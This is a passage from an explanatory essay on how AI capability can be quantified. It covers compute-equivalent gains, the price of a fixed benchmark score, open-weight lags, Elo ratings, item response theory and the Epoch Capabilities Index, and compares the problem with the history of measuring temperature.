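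Any other ranking of AI against people needs a composite score, and whoever publishes one should declare its tasks, scales and weights. It also helps to say how far the weights can move before the ranking changes. In the chess engine example, suppose housework gets some share of the total weight, and chess and writing split the rest equally. The language model then ranks above the person until housework's share reaches 39 percent. A publishing company that gives housework 5 percent should therefore prefer the model, while a hotel that gives it 80 percent should prefer the person.

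## Comparing by the compute, money or time needed for the same performance

Once someone has declared the tasks and weights behind a ranking, it can also yield a ratio, though of a different kind from Son's. We can fix one level of performance and compare what each system needed to reach it. If an old training method takes 100 days of computing to reach 60 percent on a test and a new method takes 20, the new method needs a fifth as much computing time. Days of computing have a true zero, so this factor of five is as meaningful as a ratio between two lengths in metres.

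The performance itself only has to be ordered. Write *P*ₐ(*x*) for the score that method A reaches with an amount *x* of some input. Matching means finding amounts *x* and *y* such that

*P*ₐ(*x*) = *P*ᵦ(*y*),

and the saving from using B is *x*/*y*. An order-preserving transformation gives equal scores to any two systems that had equal scores before, so it leaves *x* and *y* alone. If we report odds instead of percentages, 60 percent becomes 3 to 2 for both methods and the saving is still five.

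This ratio is robust, but it only compares how much compute, money or time the two systems need. They are compared at the same score, where they are equally good at the test, so the factor of five can't also measure how much better one of them is.

### Effective compute and the gain from reasoning

AI researchers compare training compute more often than any other input. Better methods achieve the same performance with less compute, and Epoch AI defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. For example, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, using methods four times as efficient as those of an earlier year, has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is how much the earlier methods would have needed to produce an equally good model. The factor of four is called the compute-equivalent gain.

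Epoch AI applied the idea to early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, did far better in mathematics and science than GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on, although the extra training most likely added less than 20 percent to the training compute. Epoch AI asked how much more ordinary training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1.

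1. Take the models of OpenAI's GPT series, with their training compute and their scores on one benchmark, and fit an S-shaped curve that gives the score for each amount of compute.
2. Find the point on the curve where the score equals that of o1, and read off the compute.
3. Divide this by the compute that went into GPT-4o.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, the gain was a factor of about 9. Gains were also on the order of 10 on the hardest problems in MATH, which come from high-school competitions, and on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. For Anthropic's Claude models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

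These numbers are rough because estimating compute from a curve magnifies any error in the score. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, a score that is 3 points too high doubles the estimated gain, and chance alone can easily cause a 3-point error on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. The Claude estimate also assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet differs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet only in its added reasoning training, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

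The comparison also leaves out the compute used to answer each question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much text per question as its predecessor, and switching on its extended reasoning multiplied this by another 10 to 20. The method therefore saves training compute partly by using more compute on every answer. Whether it saves compute overall depends on how many questions the model answers.

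### Why a new method has no single multiplier

The gain also depends on the level at which one matches. Here is an invented example.

| Accuracy | Compute with the old method | Compute with the new method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²³ | 5 |
| 70% | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10 |
| 80% | 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 20 |

All three savings are correct. The new method gains about 14 points per order of magnitude of compute, compared with about 10 for the old one, so its advantage grows with scale. If both trends also hold at lower scores, they cross at about 37 percent, and below that the old method needs less compute to reach the same score. Someone who tested both methods only on small models would then conclude that the new one was worse.

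Something like this happened with the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, which it replaced. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of both kinds and compared the compute they needed to predict text equally well. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute at a lenient threshold and 29 times less at a stricter one, so they treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute. If the old method uses compute *C*, the new one needs *C*/*f*(*C*), and *f* is constant only when the two designs' curves of performance against compute run parallel.

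Their other experiments suggest that most improvements since the first Transformers behave this way, but those improvements are small. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) found a similar split. Three techniques that help models of any size gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times on a small model, while the largest historical gains, of 10 to 50 times or more, appeared only at large scale. Both studies compared models that predict text equally well, and the gains on other tasks may differ.

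When a new method's efficiency gain grows with scale, buying more compute can look like a series of inventions. In the table, a developer who adopts the new method and then buys 25 times as much compute moves from the top row to the bottom one. The developer's efficiency gain over the old method rises from 5 to 20 without any new invention, while the gain measured against the new method stays at 1. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point about real algorithms, whose progress can look exponential against one baseline and be zero against another.

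### How fast the required compute falls

Matching performance across whole years of progress is even harder than matching two methods. Epoch AI collected estimates of how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls, and their error bars together range from a factor of about 1.1 to 300 a year. Its researcher's best guess was a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50, though he said his guess might change from day to day.

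One common approach is to pick a capability level, list the models that reached it, and see how their training compute declined over time. Often only a few models qualify. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that were the trend, the compute required would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, each year. More complex statistical models avoid such implausible estimates, but some assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Dropping that assumption might make the estimated rate of decline as much as nine times slower.

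It is also unclear what the estimates measure. A rate of 10 times a year implies that training became about a million times more efficient between GPT-2 in 2019 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later, and the two models don't look different enough for that to be plausible. Better training data probably explains much of the gain. Some of that data comes from other models, as in distillation, where a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the compute. Training the small model does take less compute, but the usual accounts leave out the compute used to train the teacher.

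Epoch AI still thinks a rate of several times a year is likely, because quite different approaches give similar results. That seems reasonable if the rate is treated as approximate.

### When no amount of compute would match

Matching assumes that the old method would reach the new method's performance with enough compute. Suppose the old method's accuracy levels off at 75 percent however much compute one adds. The new method then has no compute-equivalent gain at 80 percent, because no amount of compute gets the old method to that level. Calling the gain infinite would only mean that the new method can do something the old one can't, which ranks the methods without measuring the gap between them. Similarly, a model that takes in only text cannot describe a photograph it has never received, however much more text it is trained on.

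An S-shaped curve that rises towards 100 percent hides this problem, because every score below 100 percent corresponds to some amount of compute. Epoch AI warns that when the implied amount is very large, it may be purely fictional. There isn't enough text in the world for an ordinary training run many orders of magnitude larger than the largest so far.

Even when a match exists, a large number of orders of magnitude may mostly reflect the old method's weakness. If each doubling of compute with a new method achieved what a thousandfold increase did with the old one, the same improvement would take ten orders of magnitude more compute with the old method but only about one, or just over three doublings, with the new.

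### The price of a fixed score

AI systems can also be compared by the money needed to reach the same performance, which matters more to buyers than training compute. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) worked out the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The price of a fixed score fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less.

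Here too the factor depends on the test, and on how long ago a level of performance was first reached. Prices fell by a factor of 7 to 10 a year on the games and 16 to 19 a year on mathematics. They fell by a factor of 75 a year when a level of performance was new, and 4.7 a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. If so, part of the decline comes from shrinking profit margins, and price measures efficiency less directly than compute does. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics test and 3.2 a year on another.

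Economists who want a single price index for the whole market have to decide how much better each new model is. They therefore have to use the distances between scores as well as their order, which loses the main advantage of matching. Zhu (2026) built such an index in *The Price of Intelligence*, and its main version fell by about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. That is far slower than Roodman and Bye's 13-fold, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because Zhu's covers the price per token of models across the whole range of quality, while Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model at each level.

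Zhu then removed six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. The models' ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.998). But under two of the three ways of allowing for measurement error, the part of the index that reflects improving capability shrank to about half. Two scales can therefore rank models almost identically but differ by a factor of about two in how much improvement they show.

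### Lags in months

Systems can also be compared by time, measured as how long ago the leading systems performed as well as a given system does now. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses this measure to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with proprietary ones. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

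Calculating such a lag requires only the models' release dates and whether each proprietary model is at least as good as the open one. The size of the gap in scores doesn't affect the result, so Kimi would still be 93 days behind if Artificial Analysis squared all its scores or took their logarithms.

A lag in days is on a ratio scale, so Ergo's lag can be called 1.9 times Kimi's, but Ergo isn't necessarily 1.9 times as far behind in capability. The leader at the time, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, which puts Ergo 45 points behind and Kimi 31, a ratio of about 1.5. The points may not be evenly spaced either, but the two ratios could only agree if the leading score had risen at a steady pace. It rises in jumps, when a new model comes out, and between jumps the lag can grow while the models stay the same. Kimi was 64 days behind when its developers released its weights on 4 November, and the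 other 29 days of its lag are the time from then to 3 December.

Measuring a lag still requires a test to order the models, and a different test can give a different lag. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) used a cybersecurity version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best open-weight model on it at the time, GLM-5.3, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that this fell between GPT-5.4 from March, at 157, and GPT-5.5 from April, at 162, which is why the lag is given as a range. They caution that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. The longer lag might mean that open-weight models are weaker in cybersecurity, but part of the difference may be due to timing, because Kimi K3.1 Pro had not yet come out.

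In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) object to measuring all past models on one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is a product of its era. This also matters for lags, because an open-weight model can match the leaders on a test that is too easy to separate this year's models from last year's, yet remain well behind them at harder work.

A lag also can't measure the best system's current lead. For example, nobody can say how many months ahead of open-weight models Claude Fable 5.2 was in early December 2026 until one of them matches its performance.

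### Whether people fit the same method

People have compared brains and computers by compute for decades. In the late 1990s, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could match the retina's detection of edges and motion with about a billion instructions per second. Because the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, he estimated that matching the whole brain would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reviewed several ways of making such estimates. He thought 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, and found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible.

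Carlsmith's figure applies only if somebody has the right software, which may be very hard to write. A single Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, performs nearly 10¹⁵ operations per second, but what it can do depends entirely on the program it runs. Compute doesn't rank brains by ability either. A chess grandmaster and a beginner have about the same amount of compute, and an elephant has about three times as many neurons as either.

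Humans and AI systems can also be compared by the compute used in learning. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a brain performs about 6 × 10²³ operations in its first 20 years. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or roughly 30 times as many. With Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second for the brain, the factor could be anywhere from 0.3 to 3,000. Even an exact factor would not be a compute-equivalent gain, because GPT-4 and a 20-year-old do not perform equally well. Finding the point where their performance matches would require knowing how a person's abilities change with the compute of their brain, and no experiment can vary that compute while keeping the person the same. Any conversion between compute and rank among people, such as the one the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has proposed, therefore needs separate evidence.

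Money is easier to compare. Suppose an expert charges $30 to answer a science question and gets 75 percent of such questions right. GPT-5.6 Luna is equally reliable and costs 0.04 cents per answer, which is 75,000 times less. So a machine and a person who are equally good at a task could differ in price by more than Son's factor of 10,000.

### Counting orders of magnitude

The best-known attempt to forecast capability from such ratios is Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness". Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed "counting the OOMs", or orders of magnitude, of effective compute. He estimated that growing compute and better algorithms each added about half an order of magnitude a year, with further gains from turning chatbots into agents. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and expected another jump of that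 size by 2027.

Adding up orders of magnitude only works if the gains multiply, and they don't always. When Gundlach and colleagues combined improvements they had tested separately, the total gain over an LSTM was 7.9-fold, while multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold. In orders of magnitude, that is 0.9 instead of 1.3. The larger assumption is that equal numbers of orders of magnitude bring equal jumps in capability. The comparison with schoolchildren illustrates this assumption but does little to test it, because the comparison is itself a judgement about how large the earlier jump was.

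Sam Altman put the assumption into a formula of sorts in February 2025, when he wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it. With *R* for the resources and constants *a* and *b*, this becomes

intelligence = *a* + *b* · log₁₀ *R*.

Using ten times the resources adds *b* to intelligence, whatever the starting point, rather than multiplying it by a fixed number. On a literal reading of Altman, *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. A model that used 10²⁶ operations then has an intelligence of 26, and one that used 10²⁷ has an intelligence of 27, which is about 4 percent higher. If compute is counted in units of 10²⁵ operations instead, the values are 1 and 2, and the second is 100 percent higher. The ratio between the two models' intelligence therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of unit.

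The logarithm is also partly a choice. As long as capability is only ordered, one can stretch its scale so that it rises with the logarithm of compute, with the square root, or in direct proportion. Altman's rule can be tested only if some other measure fixes the distances between levels of capability. Grok 3 used ten times the training compute of Grok 2. On a scale that makes capability proportional to compute, it would be ten times as capable, but only because the scale was defined that way. On Altman's scale, if its other resources also grew tenfold, it moved up one step, and the next step of the same size would take another tenfold increase.

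## Comparing by odds of success: Elo ratings and capability indices

Contests offer one way to measure those distances. When two chess players play a few hundred games, the results show who is better and by how much. If one wins three games for every one she loses, her odds of winning are 3 to 1. Odds have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one player's odds are ten times another's. AI models can compete in the same way wherever something counts as a win, such as a higher score on a programming problem or a human judge's preference for one of two answers.

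### From odds to Elo points

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model of such contests. Each player has a strength *s*, which is a positive number, and the probability that A beats B is

*P*(A beats B) = *s*ₐ / (*s*ₐ + *s*ᵦ).

A's odds against B are then *s*ₐ/*s*ᵦ. A player of strength 30 has odds of 3 to 1 against a player of strength 10 and wins 75 percent of their games. Strengths are on a ratio scale, because multiplying every strength by the same constant changes no prediction and a strength of zero would mean losing to everyone.

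The Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed for chess, is a stretched logarithm of this strength:

*R* = 400 · log₁₀ *s* + constant.

Subtracting B's rating from A's removes the constant and leaves 400 · log₁₀(*s*ₐ/*s*ᵦ). Solving for the odds gives

*s*ₐ/*s*ᵦ = 10^((*R*ₐ − *R*ᵦ)/400).

| Rating lead | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
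| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

In a contest, then, "an order of magnitude stronger" means exactly a lead of 400 points. A player with that lead over another also has ten times the other's odds of success against any third player. Ratios of ratings are meaningless, because the constant in the formula is arbitrary.

The model predicts that odds multiply. If A's odds against B are 3 to 1 and B's odds against C are 4 to 1, A's odds against C should be 12 to 1, or a win about 92 percent of the time. Three programs that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, break this rule, and no set of ratings describes them well. So if ratings fit the results well, that is evidence that the players in that contest can be ranked on a single scale.

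In chess, a draw counts as half a win, so players with different records can get the same Elo lead. A player who wins 82 games out of 100 and draws the other 18 scores 91 points, as does one who wins 91 and loses 9. Both get a lead of about 400 Elo points.

Gaps between top AI models can be much smaller than this. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports ratings, based on human grading, of how well models build interactive 3D experiences. GPT-6.2 Astra has 1,318 and Claude Fable 5.2 has 1,271. If these are ordinary Elo points, the 47-point lead means odds of 1.3 to 1, so graders would prefer GPT-6.2 Astra's work about 57 percent of the time.

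### Why 1,000 to 1 does not mean 1,000 times better

Suppose models A and B write programs for the same 1,000 tasks, and the faster program wins each task. A wins 999 of them, each time with a program that runs 1 percent faster, and loses the other. That record gives A a lead of 1,200 Elo points, or three orders of magnitude in odds, but hardly anyone would call A 1,000 times better at coding.

A's odds of winning depend on how large A's advantage is compared with how much results vary from one contest to the next. A tiny advantage produces enormous odds if it never varies, while a large advantage produces modest odds in a game with a lot of luck, such as poker. Elo points from two different kinds of contest are therefore not comparable, even though the formula is the same.

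Changing the rules can have the same effect. If A wins 60 percent of single games against B, its odds are 1.5 to 1. If they instead play matches of 101 games, and whoever wins more games takes the match, A wins about 98 percent of matches, so its odds are nearly 50 to 1. A's lead grows from about 0.2 to 1.7 orders of magnitude, though neither player has improved.

None of this matters much for chess ratings, because being good at chess is nearly the same as winning, although this is less clear for engines that never lose to people. Most programming, by contrast, has no opponent. A shop that needs invoicing software wants the invoices to be right and doesn't care how often the software would have beaten a rival program.

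### Questions as opponents

Psychologists arrived at the same equation from a different direction. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its simplest version, the one-parameter model, a test taker of ability *X* answers a question of difficulty *Y* correctly with probability

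*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*X* − *Y*))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the question as the opponent. If *X* is the natural logarithm of the test taker's strength and *Y* is that of the question's, the formula becomes the test taker's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The model differs from Elo only in its unit. One unit of ability multiplies the odds by e (about 2.72), which corresponds to 174 Elo points.

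The S-shaped curve in this formula is the logistic curve, usually written σ. A test taker whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50 percent chance of getting it right. The chance is 73 percent if ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88 percent if it is two units above, and 27 percent if it is one unit below.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known index of this kind for AI models treats whole benchmarks as opponents. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted to compare models that had never taken the same tests. If A and B share one benchmark, and B and C share another, B's results can link A to C. They gave each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and assumed that

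score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)).

If the slope is 1, a model that scores 88 percent is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and a model that scores 27 percent is 1 unit below it. The two models are 3 units apart, so the stronger one has about 20 times the odds of success.

Unlike Elo, this formula has a slope that differs from one benchmark to another. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty (145.4 on the current scale) but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Moving from 140 to 150 on the index raises the expected score from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML, and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI. This multiplies the odds by a little over 2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI. Multiplying the odds by ten takes 29 points on WeirdML and 11 on ARC-AGI, so no fixed number of index points represents an order of magnitude the way 400 Elo points do.

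Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They assumed for simplicity that a single number could capture what a model can do, though they acknowledge that it cannot do so cleanly. The formula works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions accounted for 81 percent of the variation on average. Some of the errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several of them did worse than predicted on one that uses images.

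The formula doesn't fix the scale's zero or its unit. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues put zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an early language benchmark, which gave GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 one of 2.65. Epoch AI later defined the scale by two models, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius used the freezing and boiling points of water. GPT-5's capability is therefore 66 percent higher than GPT-4's on the original scale and 19 percent higher on the current one.

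### Scores and their error bars

Epoch AI publishes a 90 percent interval with each score. These are some of the scores from its data of 1 September 2026.

| Model | Released | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed point |
| Grok 2 | December 2024 | 130.8 | 125.8 to 131.9 |
| Grok 3 | April 2025 | 139.1 | 136.4 to 140.3 |
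| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed point |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.5 | 154.6 to 158.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |

The intervals leave no real doubt that Claude Fable 5 ranks above GPT-5.4, or that GPT-5.4 ranks above GPT-5, but they don't settle the order of the top three. If the errors are normally distributed and independent, the chance that Claude Fable 5 truly ranks above Claude Opus 5 is about 63 percent. Errors may well be correlated when two models are scored on many of the same tests, which could make the true chance higher or lower. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals only because Epoch AI measures everything else relative to them.

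Newer models have since scored higher. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart put Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 169, GPT-6.1 Sol at 168, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, without intervals. If these scores are about as uncertain as those in the table, a 1-point lead among them means very little. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top, though Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

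A model with a secure lead in the general ranking can also trail in a particular domain. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported general scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, GPT-6 Astra had 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. Neither model is ahead in every domain, so their order depends on how much weight software engineering gets. In the ECI, that weight comes from which benchmarks exist and how steep their slopes are, and nobody chose it to suit a particular user.

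### How the curve creates the distances

The more serious doubts are about the distances between scores. The logistic curve turns benchmark percentages into distances, but other S-shaped curves that rise from 0 to 100 percent turn the same percentages into different distances. For example, if three models get 50, 88.1 and 98.2 percent on one benchmark, the logistic curve spaces them equally, while the cumulative normal curve makes the second gap about a fifth smaller than the first.

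| Curve | Gap from 50% to 88.1% | Gap from 88.1% to 98.2% | Second gap ÷ first gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Normal (the cumulative bell curve) | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Cauchy (flattens very slowly) | 2.5 | 15.1 | 5.9 |

The logistic curve makes the two gaps equal. The normal curve makes the second gap, which ends at 98.2 percent, somewhat smaller than the first, and the Cauchy curve makes it about six times as large. The choice of curve matters much less in the middle of the range. For scores of 50, 60 and 70 percent, the second gap is 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2 times the first under the logistic, normal and Cauchy curves. It therefore helps that Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent.

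Having many benchmarks narrows the choice, because one set of capabilities has to fit all of them. But this works only if the benchmarks' curves all have the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. We have little reason to expect that a rise from 22 to 37 percent means the same gain in ability on a school arithmetic benchmark as on a computer repair benchmark. If each benchmark can have a rising curve of any shape, as in Mokken scaling, the data determine only the order of the models.

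Even if the logistic curve fits perfectly, it doesn't make the ECI's points equal amounts of capability. Define a new scale by

*T* = 10^((ECI − 130)/20).

On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1, GPT-5 is at 10, and a model with an ECI of 160 is at 31.6. The gap from GPT-5 to that model is more than twice the gap from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, but on the ECI it is half as large. Rewriting the formula in terms of *T* gives the same predicted scores on every benchmark, so no benchmark result could show that one scale is right and the other wrong. *T* also makes GPT-5 "ten times as capable" as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but dividing by 5 instead of 20 would make it 10,000 times as capable, which is the factor Son uses for superintelligence.

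Elo ratings can be turned into strengths in the same way, and a player with twice the strength has twice the odds of beating any given opponent. With the ECI, doubling the strength changes the odds of success by a different factor on each benchmark, because each benchmark has its own slope.

### How the choice of tests and models moves the scale

Designers want benchmarks that separate the models of their day, and this affects the fitted distances as well as the raw scores. In the earlier example, one designer's test gave A, B and C scores of 80, 40 and 20, and the other's gave them 80, 70 and 10. The logistic curve puts A and B 1.8 units apart on the first test, and B and C 1.0 apart. On the second test the gaps are 0.5 and 3.0. Changing a test's slope scales all its gaps by the same factor, so it can't change which gap is larger. No set of capabilities therefore fits both tests exactly,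 and the index is a compromise between them. A's lead over B will look larger if most designers build tests of the first kind than if most build the second.

A change in the subjects that benchmarks cover can do the same. If most of the new, hard benchmarks test mathematics and programming, models that are especially good at these subjects will gain on the index relative to other models, partly because the index now measures something slightly different. This possibility is part of a dispute over whether AI progress accelerated in 2024.

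New data can also change existing scores. Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together, and warns that a model's score may shift even when its own results haven't changed. GPT-6 Astra went from 166 in Lee's analysis to 169 in October, and Claude Fable 5.1 went from 164 to 166. Refitting could explain these increases, as could new results for the two models. GPT-6 Astra stayed ahead, and its lead grew from 2 points to 3.

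Competing measures have similar problems. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first on its own index and GPT-6 Astra second. It had just re-anchored the Elo scales of two component tests so that adding new models would change the ratings less. Five days later, the two models were tied on the index, and GPT-6 Astra's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol had grown from 4 points to 6.

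### What Epoch AI says in the scale's defence

Epoch AI agrees that a score means nothing by itself and that the zero is arbitrary. But it considers the scale linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not increase linearly with the score. For example, when Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

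Ho and colleagues suggest comparing distances with the gaps between familiar models. By their figures, o1-mini was about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" above GPT-4. This is a sensible way to use an interval scale, though the result still depends on the curve and the choice of benchmarks. As they acknowledge, such comparisons also become harder to interpret for future models. Few people could say what a system two such jumps beyond today's best could do.

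People's judgement determines how impressive a gap is, so one could test whether equal gaps are equally impressive. Experienced users could try pairs of models without knowing their names and rank the pairs by how impressive the gap is. If the rankings matched the ECI, including for gaps at opposite ends of the scale, Epoch AI's claim would have support that didn't come from the logistic curve.

Another possible defence is that the details of the curve hardly matter. Across models, a model's ECI score correlates at about 0.97 with its rank in the list. A chart of ranks over time therefore looks much like a chart of ECI scores, and replacing the logistic curve with another reasonable one would probably produce a similar chart.

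This is weaker support than it seems. Any large set of numbers with a bell-shaped distribution correlates at 0.98 with its own ranks, and evenly spread numbers correlate perfectly, so we would expect a figure of about 0.97 whether or not the distances mean anything. Ranks are also a bad measure of distance. If a company releases its next improvement as ten small updates instead of one, its best model climbs ten places instead of one, though its final capability is the same.

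### Whether ability is a quantity at all

Human ability tests have faced a deeper version of this criticism for decades. The Australian psychologist Joel Michell argues that psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, assumes that abilities are quantities when it should investigate whether they are. Length is a quantity because lengths add up, which anyone can check by laying two rods end to end. There is no equivalent check for two people's mathematical ability. On his account, psychometricians fit a model that presupposes this additive structure and report the result as a measurement, even though people could be ordered by ability without being any particular distance apart.

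We can look for such structure indirectly. In 1964 R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed that data that are only ordered can still contain evidence of an underlying quantity. Suppose that success depends only on a model's ability minus the difficulty of the test, and that we observe the following.

1. A does at least as well on test 2 as B does on test 1.
2. B does at least as well on test 3 as C does on test 2.

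Then A must do at least as well on test 3 as C does on test 1. The two observations are *A* − *D*₂ ≥ *B* − *D*₁ and *B* − *D*₃ ≥ *C* − *D*₂, and adding them gives *A* − *D*₃ ≥ *C* − *D*₁. Real results could violate this. If they passed many such checks, with enough models and difficulties, they would provide evidence that ability is a quantity, which is otherwise an assumption.

Some psychometricians reply that a suitable model already provides this evidence. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed the one-parameter model for test questions, in which a comparison between two test takers doesn't depend on the question used to make it. For example, test takers with abilities of 2 and 1 succeed 88 and 73 percent of the time on a question of difficulty 0, and 50 and 27 percent of the time on a question of difficulty 2. The gap is 15 percentage points on the easier question and 23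 on the harder one, but on both questions the abler test taker's odds of success are 2.72 times the other's. If real answers fit this pattern, ability is measured on an interval scale, and each additional unit multiplies the odds of success by 2.72.

The pattern requires every question to have the same slope, so an index built on it couldn't include both WeirdML and ARC-AGI. Designers would have to drop benchmarks until the rest fit the pattern, and those left might be a poor sample of what people want AI to do. Even a perfect fit would give distances only in the odds of answering those particular questions correctly, and distances in mathematical ability could still be different.

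Michell also pointed out a paradox in Rasch's model, where distances come entirely from inconsistency. If an AI model got every question below its level right and every question above it wrong, its odds of success would be infinite on the easier questions and zero on the harder ones. Those odds could be used to rank it against other models, but not to calculate its distance from them. It is odd for a measurement to lose its unit when the error disappears, and this suggests that the unit is partly a property of the error. The programs that were always 1 percent faster had the same effect on Elo ratings.

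### How temperature became measurable

Ability might still be measurable despite Michell's objection, because temperature was once in much the same position. Hasok Chang, a philosopher of science, tells its history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). The earliest instruments, from around 1600, showed only that one thing was warmer than another. A scale needed fixed points, and even boiling water was unreliable, because water in a very clean vessel can get hotter than its usual boiling point without boiling. A committee of the Royal Society recommended using the steam instead.

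Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water could all agree at the fixed points of 0 and 100 degrees and still disagree in between. When the mercury one read 50, the alcohol one read about 44 and the water one about 26. Finding out which liquid expands evenly with temperature would require already knowing the temperature. Similarly, we can't check whether the logistic curve turns scores into equal steps of capability without a scale of capability that doesn't depend on the curve.

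Scientists got out of the circle slowly. In the eighteenth century Jean-André de Luc mixed hot and cold water in known amounts and looked for the liquid whose thermometer reading came closest to the temperature he calculated for the mixture. Mercury did best, but his calculation assumed that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at any temperature. In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of one type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures because their readings varied with the type of glass, while air thermometers did much better. From 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without reference to any particular substance. In his final version, the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in at one to the heat it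 gives off at the other. This gave temperature a true zero and meaningful ratios, some 250 years after the first instruments.

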